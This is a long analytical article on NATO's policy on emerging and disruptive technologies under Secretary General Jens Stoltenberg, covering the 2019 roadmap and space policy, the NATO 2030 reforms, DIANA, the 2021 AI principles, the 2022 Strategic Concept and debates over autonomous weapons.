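# Jens Stoltenberg, NATO 2030 and NATO's policy on emerging and disruptive technologies

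## How new technologies reached NATO's agenda, 2018 to 2019

Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister of Norway, was Secretary General of NATO from October 2014 to October 2024. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance that twelve European and North American states founded in 1949. It had 29 members, called Allies, in 2019 and has 32 now. Under Article 5 of its treaty, they treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Member governments appoint a Secretary General for four years, and NATO records that they extended Stoltenberg's term four times. His tenure was the second longest in the post's history, which the review in The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025) interprets as a sign of the members' confidence in him.

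In those ten years NATO began making formal policy on artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous systems, quantum technology, biotechnology and space. This began in 2018 and 2019 with a programme of trials at one military command, a space policy, and a roadmap whose text NATO does not seem to have published.

### An office without a vote

NATO takes every decision by consensus. According to NATO, members do not vote at any level but consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, and sometimes they agree to disagree. The main decision-making body is the North Atlantic Council, in which every Ally sits. Ambassadors, ministers or heads of government may represent their countries there, and according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the Council's decisions have the same status whichever level it meets at.

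Under NATO's "silence procedure", a proposal circulates with a deadline, and an Ally that raises no objection in time has consented. According to *To Protect the Pledge*, an article on NATO's decision-making, this lets governments accept a text they privately dislike without losing face, and it gives the Secretary General some formal and informal influence.

The Secretary General chairs the Council but has no vote in it, and the member governments make the decisions. According to NATO, the Secretary General may propose items for discussion, offer help in disputes between members and speak for NATO in public, and also runs the International Staff, the headquarters civil service that prepares the Council's business.

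The political scientist Leonard Schütte (2026), in *Sweet Nothings*, describes how Stoltenberg changed the course of a summit despite holding a job with few formal powers. In Brussels in July 2018, President Trump threatened that the United States would go its own way unless other Allies spent more on defence. Stoltenberg called an unscheduled crisis meeting on spending, and Trump left claiming a victory. Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2022), in *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations*, add that the meeting took place in time set aside for a working session on Ukraine and Georgia. They also report that NATO officials and American diplomats pressed Allies to settle the summit's declaration before the leaders arrived, so that Trump could not derail it. Control of the timetable and the draft gave these officials real power over the summit, although they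 could not make any government agree.

### The seven areas

NATO's term for the subject is "emerging and disruptive technologies", or EDTs: new technologies that it expects to change the way armed forces fight or deter wars. Allied Command Transformation, in *NATO Defence Ministers Meeting* (2019), defined them by their rapid and major effect on existing technologies and established practices. This command, ACT for short, is responsible for adapting NATO's forces to future needs. Its definition would fit almost any successful invention, so the list of areas matters more. In NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page with a timeline of its policies, the original list of 2019 has seven entries:

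- Data from sensors, satellites and supply systems feed every other technology on the list, and armed forces collect more of them than their staffs can read.
- AI can sort those data, recognise objects in images and shorten the time a commander needs to reach a decision.
- Autonomy allows aircraft, boats and vehicles to operate with little human control, which keeps crews out of danger and lets a force field more machines than it has pilots.
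- Quantum technologies could help detect submarines and navigate without satellites, while a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that armed forces use.
- Biotechnology and human enhancement could bring better treatment of the wounded and greater endurance for soldiers, and could also help an enemy make new biological weapons.
- Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, which leaves a defender little time to track and intercept them.
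- Space holds the satellites that armed forces use to navigate, communicate and detect missile launches.

The seven technologies differed in kind and in maturity. Data are a resource, space is a place, and hypersonic missiles were a class of weapon that China, as Stoltenberg pointed out that December, had already displayed. Useful quantum sensors were still years away. A single plan for all seven could do little more than group separate pieces of work, and NATO went on to write separate strategies and revise the list.

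### From demonstrations to a roadmap

In 2018 Allied Command Transformation, one of NATO's military commands, started its Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Roadmap, the earliest such roadmap on the public record. It took a "bottom-up" approach. The command would start with quick demonstrations in realistic operational conditions rather than a policy paper, use them to learn what opportunities and threats a technology presented, and so prepare NATO and its members to use it.

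NATO defence ministers discussed the security implications of new technologies when they met in Brussels on 26 and 27 June 2019. Stoltenberg had named the subject beforehand as one of the main topics. They were joined for the discussion by Federica Mogherini, the European Union's foreign policy chief, and colleagues from Finland and Sweden, which were not yet NATO members. Stoltenberg called the field a promising one for cooperation between NATO and the EU. General André Lanata, who led ACT, told the meeting that innovation was mainly a matter of changing processes, skills and attitudes, including a willingness to accept the risk of failure.

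On 1 October 2019 Lanata hosted the members of the Council and of the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, in Genval, Belgium, for a discussion of disruptive technologies. NATO presented the event as a follow-up to the 2018 Brussels summit, where leaders had promised better intelligence, planning and decision-making, and as part of its efforts to use data science and machine learning to improve all three. Stoltenberg told the meeting that how NATO understood and adopted these technologies would "largely determine our future security".

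Later in October 2019, defence ministers formally approved an Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Roadmap, according to *NATO: Ready for the Future*, a NATO brochure on its work in 2018 and 2019. The roadmap has the same name as ACT's 2018 programme and may well have grown out of it, but neither the brochure nor NATO's later timeline connects the two. ACT had described a series of trials, while the ministers approved a structure for policy work.

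### What the leaders agreed in London

Leaders met in London on 3 and 4 December 2019 for NATO's seventieth anniversary. Their nine-paragraph declaration does not mention the roadmap, artificial intelligence, quantum technology or the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies". Paragraph 6 has one general sentence on the subject, in which the leaders wrote that they were "addressing the breadth and scale of new technologies" to keep their technological edge while preserving their values and norms. The rest of the paragraph covers resilience, secure communications including 5G, space, cyber attacks, hybrid tactics, human security and China. In paragraph 7, the leaders asked Stoltenberg for a proposal on a "reflection process", the origin of NATO 2030.

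The evidence that the leaders agreed a roadmap therefore comes from other documents. The plainest is a statement to the British Parliament on 20 December 2019, in which the host country's foreign secretary said that Allies had agreed a roadmap for NATO's response to emerging and disruptive technologies such as AI and quantum computing (Raab, 2019). In NATO's own timeline, the leaders agreed an "Implementation Roadmap" that December. When NATO presented a report on technology trends in 2020, it described the technologies themselves as "endorsed" by the leaders in London.

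Stoltenberg said little about emerging and disruptive technologies at his closing press conference. According to NATO's transcript, he first announced the readiness of more forces, the new status of space, a counter-terrorism plan and a commitment on 5G. He then mentioned, in a single line among "a range of other decisions", how to keep NATO's edge in the face of these technologies. Reporters asked about Turkey, Trump, Russia, China and Macron's remark that NATO was "brain dead", but none asked about the technologies.

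The ministers' approval in October and the leaders' in December are easy to reconcile. A Council decision is equally valid at every level, so the ministers' approval was enough to make the roadmap NATO policy, and the leaders could add only political weight. The "Implementation Roadmap" may also have been a more detailed version of what the ministers had approved, but nobody outside NATO can tell without the text.

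Only two summaries of the roadmap are public, both by NATO. In its 2019 brochure, NATO says the roadmap was meant to structure its work across key technology areas and enable Allies to consider what the technologies mean for deterrence and defence, capability development, legal and ethical norms, and arms control. The timeline, in a version updated in November 2026, adds the seven areas but mentions only deterrence and defence and capability development. NATO offers those two as examples, so the omission of the others proves little. The brochure shows that law, ethics and arms control were part of the task from the beginning, two years before NATO adopted any principles for military AI. Neither summary gives a budget, a deadline or a body in charge, so it is hard to judge from outside whether anyone carried the roadmap out.

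### Space, from 2019 to 2023

Work on space moved faster than work on the other six areas and left a fuller public record. Defence ministers approved NATO's first overarching space policy at the June 2019 meeting. Allied Command Transformation said it had worked on the policy for many months with Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. The policy gave NATO a modest role as a forum where Allies share information, make their systems work together, and ensure that NATO operations get the support they need from satellites owned by individual countries. NATO did not intend to put weapons in space or want to become a space power in its own right.

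The next step was to call space an "operational domain", a setting for which NATO plans and prepares as it does for land, sea, air and cyberspace. At a press conference in November 2019, Stoltenberg said he expected foreign ministers to agree to this the following day. A Reuters reporter asked how NATO could avoid giving the impression that it was trying to take ownership of space. Stoltenberg replied, without addressing ownership, that military missions need communications, navigation and imagery, which all depend on space, and that it was important for Allies to coordinate their efforts. He had already noted that NATO countries owned about half of the roughly 2,000 satellites then in orbit. On this account, NATO was organising the use of what its members already had.

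A reporter from *Jane's Defence Weekly* pressed Stoltenberg further, asking whether NATO's early-warning picture would be linked to the Space Command that the United States was setting up. The reporter said the United States meant to put weapons in space. Stoltenberg repeated that NATO would not deploy weapons in space and declined to discuss its links with national commands. His promise applied to NATO as an organisation and did not bind the United States, the Ally with the largest space forces, so it did not answer the reporter's point about American weapons.

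The *Financial Times* asked Stoltenberg whether an attack on a satellite could trigger Article 5. He replied that any Ally could already request consultations over any threat. He said NATO would decide case by case and would not tell an adversary where the threshold lay. Two weeks later in London, leaders declared space the fifth operational domain.

At their Brussels summit in June 2021, the leaders adopted that answer as an agreed position, stating that attacks to, from or within space could lead the Council to invoke Article 5, again case by case. The threshold stayed as vague as Stoltenberg had left it, but the warning to potential attackers now came from all the Allies. In February 2023 a group of Allies, with Finland and Sweden, launched Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space, a voluntary scheme to pool national and commercial satellite imagery and give NATO better access to it.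 The scheme closely fits the 2019 policy because countries and companies still own the satellites.

### Whose work it was

On the public record, Stoltenberg convened discussions of this agenda and promoted it publicly more than he devised it. ACT was already working on its roadmap in 2018 and did much of the work on the space policy, and its commander hosted the Genval meeting. Other work came from ordinary military planning. A group of Allies, fourteen by late 2019, had been developing unmanned naval systems together since October 2018, and NATO had asked industry how AI, big data and quantum computing might help replace its AWACS radar aircraft after 2035.

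Pressure also came from allies. According to an analysis on War on the Rocks, American warnings about the Chinese company Huawei and 5G networks, aided by quiet consultations at NATO headquarters, led foreign ministers to put China on the agenda in April 2019. The United States had made 5G a political issue, which helps to explain why the London Declaration mentioned 5G but not AI.

Stoltenberg's public contributions were smaller. He put technology among the main topics for ministers in June, spoke at Genval, publicly defended the space decision, and named AI and autonomous and hypersonic systems in his foreword to the 2019 brochure. He may have done more in private, as he did at the 2018 summit, but no public source shows who drafted the roadmap or whether any Ally had to be persuaded.

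Scholars of Stoltenberg's tenure have focused on subjects other than technology. Schütte's *Why NATO survived Trump* (2021) covers burden-sharing and Russia. Drawing on more than twenty interviews with senior officials, it concludes that Stoltenberg's responses were a necessary factor in changing Trump's stance on burden-sharing and helped NATO keep a firm policy of deterrence toward Russia. Neither the article's abstract nor Schütte's summary of it in *6+1 Questions* (2021) mentions technology, although the summary credits Stoltenberg with driving NATO's adaptation to the rise of China. Dijkstra and colleagues, including Schütte, compared NATO with the UN's climate secretariat and the World Trade Organization. They found Stoltenberg's office strong in leadership, staff structure, agenda-setting and outside contacts, but their NATO case also covers only burden-sharing and Russia. They set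 out to explain how officials could respond to Trump, not how far those responses determined the outcome.

These studies make it plausible that a Secretary General can shape what governments decide. They are weaker evidence that Stoltenberg did so on technology in 2019, because they describe a crisis in which one president threatened to leave. The technology roadmap met no public opposition that would have required the same skills.

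## The NATO 2030 initiative, from proposal to agreement, 2020 to 2021

NATO 2030, the reform initiative that put new technologies before Allied leaders for decision, grew out of a complaint about the alliance's politics. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in an interview on 21 October 2019 that "what we are currently experiencing is the brain death of NATO". The Economist's *Emmanuel Macron warns Europe* reported the remark that November, along with his warning that European countries could no longer rely on America to defend NATO allies. AFP's *France's Macron says NATO experiencing 'brain death'* (2019) gave his grievances as Turkey acting alone in Syria and poor coordination between Europe and the United States.

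Jamie Shea, a former senior NATO official, traces the initiative to that interview. In *Getting NATO ready for the rest of the 21st century* (2021), Shea writes that Macron later said he thought NATO worked well as a military planning organisation, but was troubled that too many Allies acted alone without first telling the Council.

The reflection process that leaders requested in London in December 2019 fits this diagnosis, because its purpose was to strengthen NATO's "political dimension including consultation". The Council settled the mandate on 25 February 2020, and in April Stoltenberg appointed ten independent experts, the Reflection Group, to advise him. He gave them three tasks: to recommend ways to reinforce unity among Allies, to increase consultation between them, and to strengthen NATO's political role against current and future threats. None mentioned technology, though the last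 was broad enough to cover it.

### How technology entered

Stoltenberg launched NATO 2030 in an online speech on 8 June 2020. He wanted NATO to stay strong militarily, become more united politically and take a broader approach globally. As part of the global approach, according to NATO's transcript, he said that Allies should work more closely with Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea to set norms and standards in space and cyberspace and "on new technologies and global arms control". He also said that the rise of China was intensifying a race for technological supremacy. At this stage he treated technology mainly as a subject for diplomacy, and the speech contained no plan for research, start-ups or a new technology body.

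In July 2020 Stoltenberg announced a second group of advisers, the Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, with 12 members from universities and industry in Allied countries. On 28 September it met NATO's Innovation Board, a panel of senior NATO officials under the Deputy Secretary General, Mircea Geoană. The experts discussed quantum technologies and data as a strategic resource. They also advised the Board to rethink NATO's dealings with companies outside the defence industry and to develop strong ethical principles (NATO, 2020).

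In their first annual report, the experts went further, advising NATO on how to finance innovation, build a network of innovation centres and raise technical literacy among its staff. David van Weel, the NATO official in charge of emerging security challenges, responded that NATO had to win "the technological adoption race". His phrase places the difficulty in getting inventions into use, which calls for different remedies than a shortage of inventions would.

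In an October 2020 speech to GLOBSEC, a security conference, Stoltenberg argued that Allies had to coordinate as they developed new military systems. Ships from two NATO countries can always sail side by side, he said, but if they cannot share information or connect their radars, they "may as well be in different oceans". He promised proposals to maintain NATO's technological edge, develop common principles and standards, and increase cooperation in areas such as joint research. Answering a question afterwards, he said that the military industry had once driven technological change but that the civilian sector increasingly did so now, according to NATO's transcript. That observation explains why his later proposal centred on start-ups.

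### What the experts advised

The Reflection Group, co-chaired by Thomas de Maizière of Germany and Wess Mitchell of the United States, delivered its report on 25 November 2020, after more than ninety video meetings with over two hundred people. *NATO 2030: United for a New Era* (de Maizière, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020) contains 138 recommendations. One of its thirteen chapters on threats and challenges covers technology, and others cover Russia, China, terrorism and climate change.

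The group accepted that national governments had the main responsibility for developing advanced equipment, and that much innovation took place at national or EU level, but it wanted NATO to coordinate. It wrote that Allies had no transatlantic body for sharing information on the security aspects of new technologies, and that NATO should become that body. It also called for a "digital summit" of governments and companies to find gaps in Allies' AI strategies, norms and research, and to guard against hostile uses of AI.

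Two of the recommendations would have affected national decisions. NATO's defence planning process gives each Ally targets for the forces and equipment it should provide. The Reflection Group wanted these targets to include new technologies, and wanted NATO to count technological modernisation when judging whether an Ally was carrying a fair share of the burden. It also asked whether a four-year planning cycle was too slow for new technologies. The group also made recommendations about NATO's own staff, proposing an accelerated training programme for leaders and officials, the recruitment of AI specialists, and a mentoring partnership with selected technology firms.

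The group ended the chapter with its most ambitious idea, worded cautiously. NATO "should consider" an equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, or of the European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint defence research. Each spends from a single central budget. The group did not propose where NATO would find one and left that problem, the hardest part of the idea, to the governments.

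In its chapter on arms control, the group asked NATO to develop an international agenda for military uses of new technologies. The model was NATO's part in the force-reduction talks of the 1970s, which eventually led to a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The group wanted the agenda to cover technologies useful for Allies' own defence while limiting adversaries' access to technologies that could threaten strategic stability. These aims conflict, since Russia or China would have little reason to sign an agreement designed to keep technologies from them. The second aim therefore looks more like export control than arms control. The precedent was also discouraging, since the group itself listed Russia's "suspension" of the treaty among the failures of the existing system.

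In November 2020, Stoltenberg also announced a group of 14 younger advisers, born between 1981 and 1996. This NATO 2030 Young Leaders Group reported early the next year. *Embrace the change, guard the values* (2021) proposed a new body called STRIVE, which would identify promising technologies early, support research on them and speed up their adoption. A network of scouts would look for start-ups across the Alliance. "Coalitions of willing" Allies would make the risky investments, giving priority to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

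The young leaders gave ethics more attention than the older experts had in their technology chapter. They wanted detailed guidelines for developing, testing and using new military technologies, especially biotechnology and AI, and they wanted Stoltenberg to lead the effort to agree on them. They also recommended closer alignment of export controls and of checks on foreign investment in high-tech companies, and a quick move to encryption that a quantum computer could not break. Their plan for voluntary groups of investors came closer than any other outside advice to what leaders adopted.

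### Stoltenberg's proposal of February 2021

On 11 February 2021 Stoltenberg sent the Allies' ambassadors a paper with eight headings for the coming summit. He explained that some of his proposals built on the Reflection Group's work and others started from its analysis. He said he had also drawn on talks with Allies and on the young leaders. NATO staff would examine the rest of the 138 recommendations separately. Under the third heading, technology, *Food for Thought Paper* (Stoltenberg, 2021) proposed "a NATO defence innovation initiative" to promote interoperability (the ability of Allied forces to work together) and encourage transatlantic cooperation.

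He gave two reasons. The first was that NATO had always relied on better technology than its adversaries to deter them, and rivals were now challenging that lead. The second was that if some Allies adopted new technologies much faster than others, their forces would find it harder to operate together and their political unity would suffer. He raised a similar concern on 15 February, when he told reporters that aircraft, tanks, ships and drones from different countries had to be able to communicate, Defense News reported.

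The paper was much less definite about what the initiative would do. It "could" find and work with start-ups on dual-use technologies, support research projects, bring companies and universities together, and examine how to give Allies better information, training and advice. Stoltenberg named no budget, legal form, location or membership rule. Diplomats often leave such gaps on purpose in a paper meant to open a discussion, and these let governments decide much of what the initiative would become.

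Elsewhere in the paper, Stoltenberg wanted Allies to agree common principles and standards for the defence uses of new technologies, to consult at NATO on export controls and technology transfer, and to review each year the weaknesses that foreign ownership might create in critical technologies. He left out the digital summit, the comparison with DARPA and the arms control agenda for new technologies. On 4 June, however, when asked about Russian hypersonic missiles, he said that arms control mattered even more now that disruptive technologies were going into new weapons, according to NATO's transcript.

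### The dispute over common funding

The first proposal in Stoltenberg's paper was "a substantial expansion of common funding", the money that all Allies pay into shared NATO budgets, to support deterrence and defence rather than innovation. Countries normally pay for the troops and aircraft they send on NATO deployments. Stoltenberg wanted the shared budgets to cover some of the cost of battlegroups in countries bordering Russia, air policing, naval deployments and exercises. The Associated Press reported in Lethbridge News Now that the money would not pay for active operations outside NATO territory.

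Stoltenberg told Janes that shared payment would show a stronger commitment to Article 5, encourage Allies to provide more forces and share the burden more fairly. He wrote in his paper that NATO had persistent shortages of high-readiness forces and naval capabilities, and that under the existing system the Allies that filled these gaps also bore the cost.

By late May, France was firmly resisting the plan. *France resists more joint funding of 'brain dead' NATO* (Emmott, Siebold and Salaün, 2021) cites four diplomats and a French defence source. The diplomats put the plan's cost at about 20 billion dollars over ten years, a figure that does not appear in Stoltenberg's paper. NATO's common budgets then totalled about 2.5 billion dollars a year, or 0.3 per cent of Allied defence spending, compared with a historical average of about 0.5 per cent. Adding the 20 billion in equal yearly amounts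 would have increased those budgets by about four fifths and returned them to roughly their historical share. The increase would have been very large for NATO as an organisation but small compared with what its members spent on their own forces.

The French source objected to the principle as well as the amount, saying that a steep rise in common budgets would replace national responsibility with "the dilution of responsibility" and that France's answer would be "clearly no". France also expected little benefit for its own military priorities and feared that the plan would draw money and attention away from weak defence capabilities in the EU. It already met NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of economic output on defence. Shea says that France has long held that "costs should lie where they fall", and that Allies meeting the target did not want to pay again for less committed ones.

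Nobody had published the formula that would determine whether France lost money on the fund. A country that deployed more than its share of forces in eastern Europe could have received more than it paid in. But France's largest operation at the time was in the Sahel, which the fund would not have covered. This may help explain why the French government saw so little benefit in the fund.

Germany, other European Allies and Canada also had doubts, and wanted to know what the money would buy before they agreed to pay, according to Emmott and colleagues. One diplomat also said Florence Parly, the French armed forces minister, was upset that Stoltenberg had made the outline public in February. Publicity is one of the few tools available to a Secretary General, who has no vote, but here it seems to have annoyed a government whose consent Stoltenberg needed.

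Stoltenberg was still making the case on 4 June, ten days before the summit, when he said that investing together was more efficient and sent a message of unity. By then his list of uses had grown to include cyber defences, "cutting-edge capabilities" and training for partner countries, according to NATO's transcript.

### From initiative to accelerator

The innovation initiative changed over the same months. On 1 June Allies agreed to set up a "defence innovation accelerator", with extra money from participating countries. Simona Soare, a defence researcher, gives the fullest public explanation in *Innovation as Adaptation*, a German Marshall Fund brief published that month. Soare (2021) writes that Stoltenberg's initiative met "political roadblocks" and that Allies instead chose the accelerator, a more flexible instrument that countries could opt into and that stayed outside the common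 budget.

Soare does not identify the Allies that raised obstacles or describe their objections. France is an obvious candidate, given its views on common funding, but Emmott and colleagues report French resistance only to the general funding plan and do not mention the innovation initiative. Stoltenberg's paper had not asked for common funding for innovation. The two disputes took place in the same spring, but the evidence does not show that one caused the other.

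In February the proposal was a list of things that an initiative could do. By 4 June it was more concrete, and Stoltenberg was describing a centre with one site in North America and one in Europe, which would bring Allies together with researchers, industry and start-ups. The purpose was the same, but there was no longer any expectation that all Allies would pay.

That concession weakened Stoltenberg's original argument about preventing a technological gap between Allies, because a voluntary scheme does most for those that join it. Soare warned of a "two-speed, two-tier alliance". The United States, France, Britain and the Netherlands already had national approaches to new technologies, she wrote, while most central and eastern European members saw them as a distant prospect for their armed forces. She recommended easier technology transfer between Allies, so that smaller countries could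 specialise. However, NATO needs consensus to act, and the voluntary design let governments that wanted an accelerator start one without persuading every other government to pay for it.

### What leaders agreed in Brussels

Leaders met in Brussels on 14 June 2021 and agreed to NATO 2030, an agenda of eight points. On technology, they decided to launch a civil-military Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) and to establish a NATO Innovation Fund, "where Allies who so wish" could support start-ups working on dual-use technologies. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communique* (2021) makes only the fund explicitly voluntary. That passage leaves open how Allies would pay for DIANA, although Stoltenberg had described DIANA ten days earlier as a scheme for willing countries.

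The fund had no counterpart in Stoltenberg's February paper. Soare credits both the Reflection Group and the Advisory Group with ideas for an advanced projects agency and a NATO investment bank. The Reflection Group's technology chapter includes the agency but not the bank, so the financial idea probably came more from the Advisory Group, whose remit included how to pay for innovation.

Leaders dealt with common funding, the first of Stoltenberg's eight headings, in a separate paragraph outside their eight-point list. They agreed to increase resources, "including as necessary NATO common funding starting in 2023", but named no sum and put off the specific requirements until 2022. This was more than the study some diplomats had predicted in May, but much less than a commitment to 20 billion dollars.

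Governments loosened other proposals in a similar way. Stoltenberg had asked for measurable national targets for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attack and disruption, but leaders let each Ally decide how to set and meet its own goals. Leaders answered his request for a new training command with a promise of more training. Technology fared better, with leaders agreeing to two named institutions. The eight points omit the common principles he wanted for new technologies, but in February defence ministers had already endorsed a technology strategy that was to be based on principles of responsible use.

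| What the experts advised | What Stoltenberg proposed | What leaders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a research agency modelled on DARPA or the European Defence Fund | A defence innovation initiative to work with start-ups, companies and universities | DIANA, a civil-military accelerator |
| An investment bank, or voluntary coalitions to make risky investments | No investment body | A NATO Innovation Fund for Allies that wish to join |
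| NATO as the main coordinating body, and a digital summit with companies | Wider consultation, including on export controls and technology transfer | Broader consultation on all security matters, and technological cooperation; no digital summit |
| An ethical framework and an arms control agenda for new technologies | Common principles and standards for defence uses | Neither in the eight-point agenda |

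## The Strategic Concept and the technology strategies, 2021 to 2024

The technology strategy that defence ministers endorsed in February 2021 has the short title "Foster and Protect", and NATO still describes it as the overarching strategy for its work on emerging and disruptive technologies. It aims to help Allies develop and adopt dual-use technologies coherently, and to protect them from hostile uses of new technology and from rivals' interference in Allied research and companies.

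These aims can conflict. To adopt technology faster, NATO planned to work with universities, start-ups and partner countries, which means discussing military problems with people who have never held a defence contract. Protecting technology means finding out who those people are and who finances them. NATO went on to write separate policies for individual technologies, and the next one was on AI.

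### Six principles for military AI

Defence ministers agreed NATO's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO published a summary. Its authors wanted Allies to set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster, protect their own systems and guard against malicious uses by others. The core of the summary is a set of six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every type of military AI throughout its life:

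- Lawfulness means that Allies develop and use AI within national and international law, including human rights law and humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict.
- Responsibility and accountability mean that people exercise judgement and care, and that it is clear which humans answer for what a system does.
- Explainability and traceability mean that users and reviewers can understand a system well enough for their purposes and can check how it was made.
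- Reliability means that developers define exactly what a system is for, then test its safety, security and robustness in those uses.
- Governability means that a system does what its makers intended, that people can interact with it and detect unintended effects, and that it can be disengaged or switched off if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation means taking active steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and in the data behind them.

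NATO's summary requires "appropriate levels" of judgement and care, "appropriately understandable" systems and "appropriate" human-machine interaction, but it does not define "appropriate". Such wording makes it easier for thirty governments to agree and lets each decide later how strict to be. NATO called the principles a baseline and noted that some Allies already had their own. It promised to assess risks before it deploys AI, but the summary contains no matching promise from the Allies.

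### The 2022 Strategic Concept

At the Brussels summit in June 2021, leaders had also asked Stoltenberg to lead work on a new Strategic Concept, the document that sets out NATO's purpose, the threats it sees and its main tasks. NATO (2022) describes a round of consultations, including four seminars in Allied capitals, after which the Allies negotiated the text. Stoltenberg could influence the early discussion, but governments decided the final wording. Leaders adopted the Concept in Madrid on 29 June 2022.

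Paragraph 17 of the Concept gives a general assessment of technology in three sentences. It describes emerging and disruptive technologies as a source of opportunities and risks, as "key arenas of global competition" and as an increasing influence on success in battle (NATO, 2022). The preceding paragraph gives more detail on the risks, stating that rivals are investing in technologies that could restrict access to space, damage infrastructure and weaken Allied defences. Neither paragraph explains what the opportunities are.

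In paragraph 24 of the Concept, leaders promised to speed up NATO's digital transformation, invest more in new technologies and adopt them together. They also promised to work with private companies, protect the places where innovation happens, shape technical standards and commit to principles of responsible use. They set no spending figure or deadline. The Concept does not mention AI, quantum technology or autonomous weapons by name, which is understandable in a document meant to last about ten years. It left the details to the separate strategies.

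The previous Strategic Concept, from 2010, treated technology more briefly. It singled out laser weapons, electronic warfare and technologies that impede access to space as trends likely to affect NATO's planning. In it, leaders promised to keep the Alliance at the front "in assessing the security impact of emerging technologies" and to take the threats into account in military plans. In 2022, leaders went further and promised to buy new technologies and help write the standards for them.

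Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is more visible in the rest of the new Concept than in the technology paragraphs, which do not mention Ukraine. In 2010 leaders had described the Euro-Atlantic area as "at peace" and hoped for a strategic partnership with Russia. In 2022 they wrote that the area was "not at peace" and called Russia the most significant and direct threat to Allies' security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation, noted that the Concept responded to the invasion by emphasising air and missile defence, forward defence and pre-positioned ammunition. Most of that is conventional military preparation. The AI strategy and the decision to create DIANA both predate the invasion, so the war may have made the technology agenda more urgent but did not create it.

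The Concept kept several NATO 2030 ideas, including technological edge, closer consultation, climate change and ties with countries in the Indo-Pacific. It called resilience "a national responsibility and a collective commitment", which preserved the freedom governments had kept in 2021. Leaders also promised that common funding would match the challenges, but again gave no figure. The Concept does not name DIANA or the NATO Innovation Fund.

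The Strategic Concept left out the arms control agenda for new technologies that the Reflection Group had proposed. Its general paragraphs on arms control cover Russian violations, weapons of mass destruction, missiles and risk reduction, but do not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

### The Autonomy Implementation Plan

On 13 October 2022, according to NATO, defence ministers approved the alliance's first plan for autonomous systems, the Autonomy Implementation Plan, and created a board to oversee the responsible use of AI and data. The plan's public summary lists seven desired outcomes, mostly about getting such systems into service.

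Allies are to reach a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, which suggests that they did not yet have one. They are to deploy connected groups of systems from different countries and manage different levels of autonomy within them. They are also to adopt common standards and doctrine, hold regular exercises and experiments that lead to deployment "at scale", and defend against new kinds of threat. The last two outcomes are clear procedures for introducing AI-enabled systems in line with the six principles and international law, and public trust in how the Alliance uses them. The summary gives no date or measure for any of the seven outcomes.

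The section on responsible use is based on two existing sets of principles. NATO applied the first, the six AI principles, to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". These principles may not cover a weapon that homes in on radar signals by fixed rules, because it can operate autonomously without AI. The second set is the guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they discuss lethal autonomous weapons. NATO promised to "align" with these and repeated two of them: that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for dealing with the issue.

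NATO gave the new Data and AI Review Board the task of putting the AI principles into practice. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), the board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. It would be a process standard, governing how teams develop and check a system rather than setting a score the system must reach. Leaders of NATO projects would assess their own compliance with the principles, and NATO bodies would have to meet the standard once the board issued it.

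Allies can choose whether to use the board's tools. This limits the board's reach over weapons, because national armed forces own most of them. In late 2022 NATO itself was testing AI in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis. The board also had instructions not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption. It first met in February 2023 to start work on the standard. NATO's timeline, updated in November 2026, lists the start of this work but no finished standard.

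In the autonomy summary, NATO warns that rivals may use disinformation to create public distrust of autonomous systems, and Allies undertake to counter it. The AI and quantum summaries contain nearly the same sentence. None of them explains how officials should tell a hostile campaign from ordinary public criticism, which matters because public trust is one of the policy's goals.

### A drone that selects its own targets

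The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", a definition quoted in a draft resolution of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE). An attack drone bought by an Ally's army would meet this definition if it could fly to a given area, recognise military vehicles with its camera and strike one without an operator's approval.

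Under the plan, the army would have to use the drone lawfully and make clear which people were responsible for it. It would have to define the drone's uses, test it for those uses and keep it understandable enough to review. It would also need a way to disengage or deactivate the drone if it behaved in unintended ways. A drone that nobody had tested against civilian vehicles would probably fail these requirements.

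NATO's AI strategy and autonomy summary do not settle whether a person must approve each target. The autonomy summary sets no standard of human control, and the word "human" appears in it only as part of "humanitarian". The closest provisions are in the AI strategy, where NATO asks for clear human responsibility and appropriate human-machine interaction. One army could argue that it meets both requirements if an officer chooses the area and type of target before launch, while another could cite the same principles to require an operator to confirm every strike.

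Deactivation is also difficult in practice. Armies want drones that choose their own targets partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to an operator. Once the link is lost, the operator cannot switch the drone off, so the drone would have to detect its own error and abort. The principle does not specify whether a person or the machine must be able to stop the attack.

The summary also does not specify how long the drone may search, how large an area it may cover or whether it may attack people as well as vehicles. Those rules would have to come from national law, military orders and certification, since the AI strategy accepts national procedures as an alternative to NATO's. Any other rules are left to the CCW, where later talks could add requirements, since NATO described its work as complementary to guidelines "agreed or to be agreed" there.

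### The dispute over a treaty

On the day ministers approved the autonomy plan, Stop Killer Robots (2022), a coalition of 190 civil society organisations, told a committee of the UN General Assembly that it wanted a new international legal framework for autonomous weapons. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) called on countries to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, because talks there had failed to produce "even voluntary commitments" since 2014. Human Rights Watch was criticising the CCW rather than NATO's plan, but the criticism also affects the plan because NATO had used the CCW's 2019 principles as a guide and named the convention as an appropriate place for further work.

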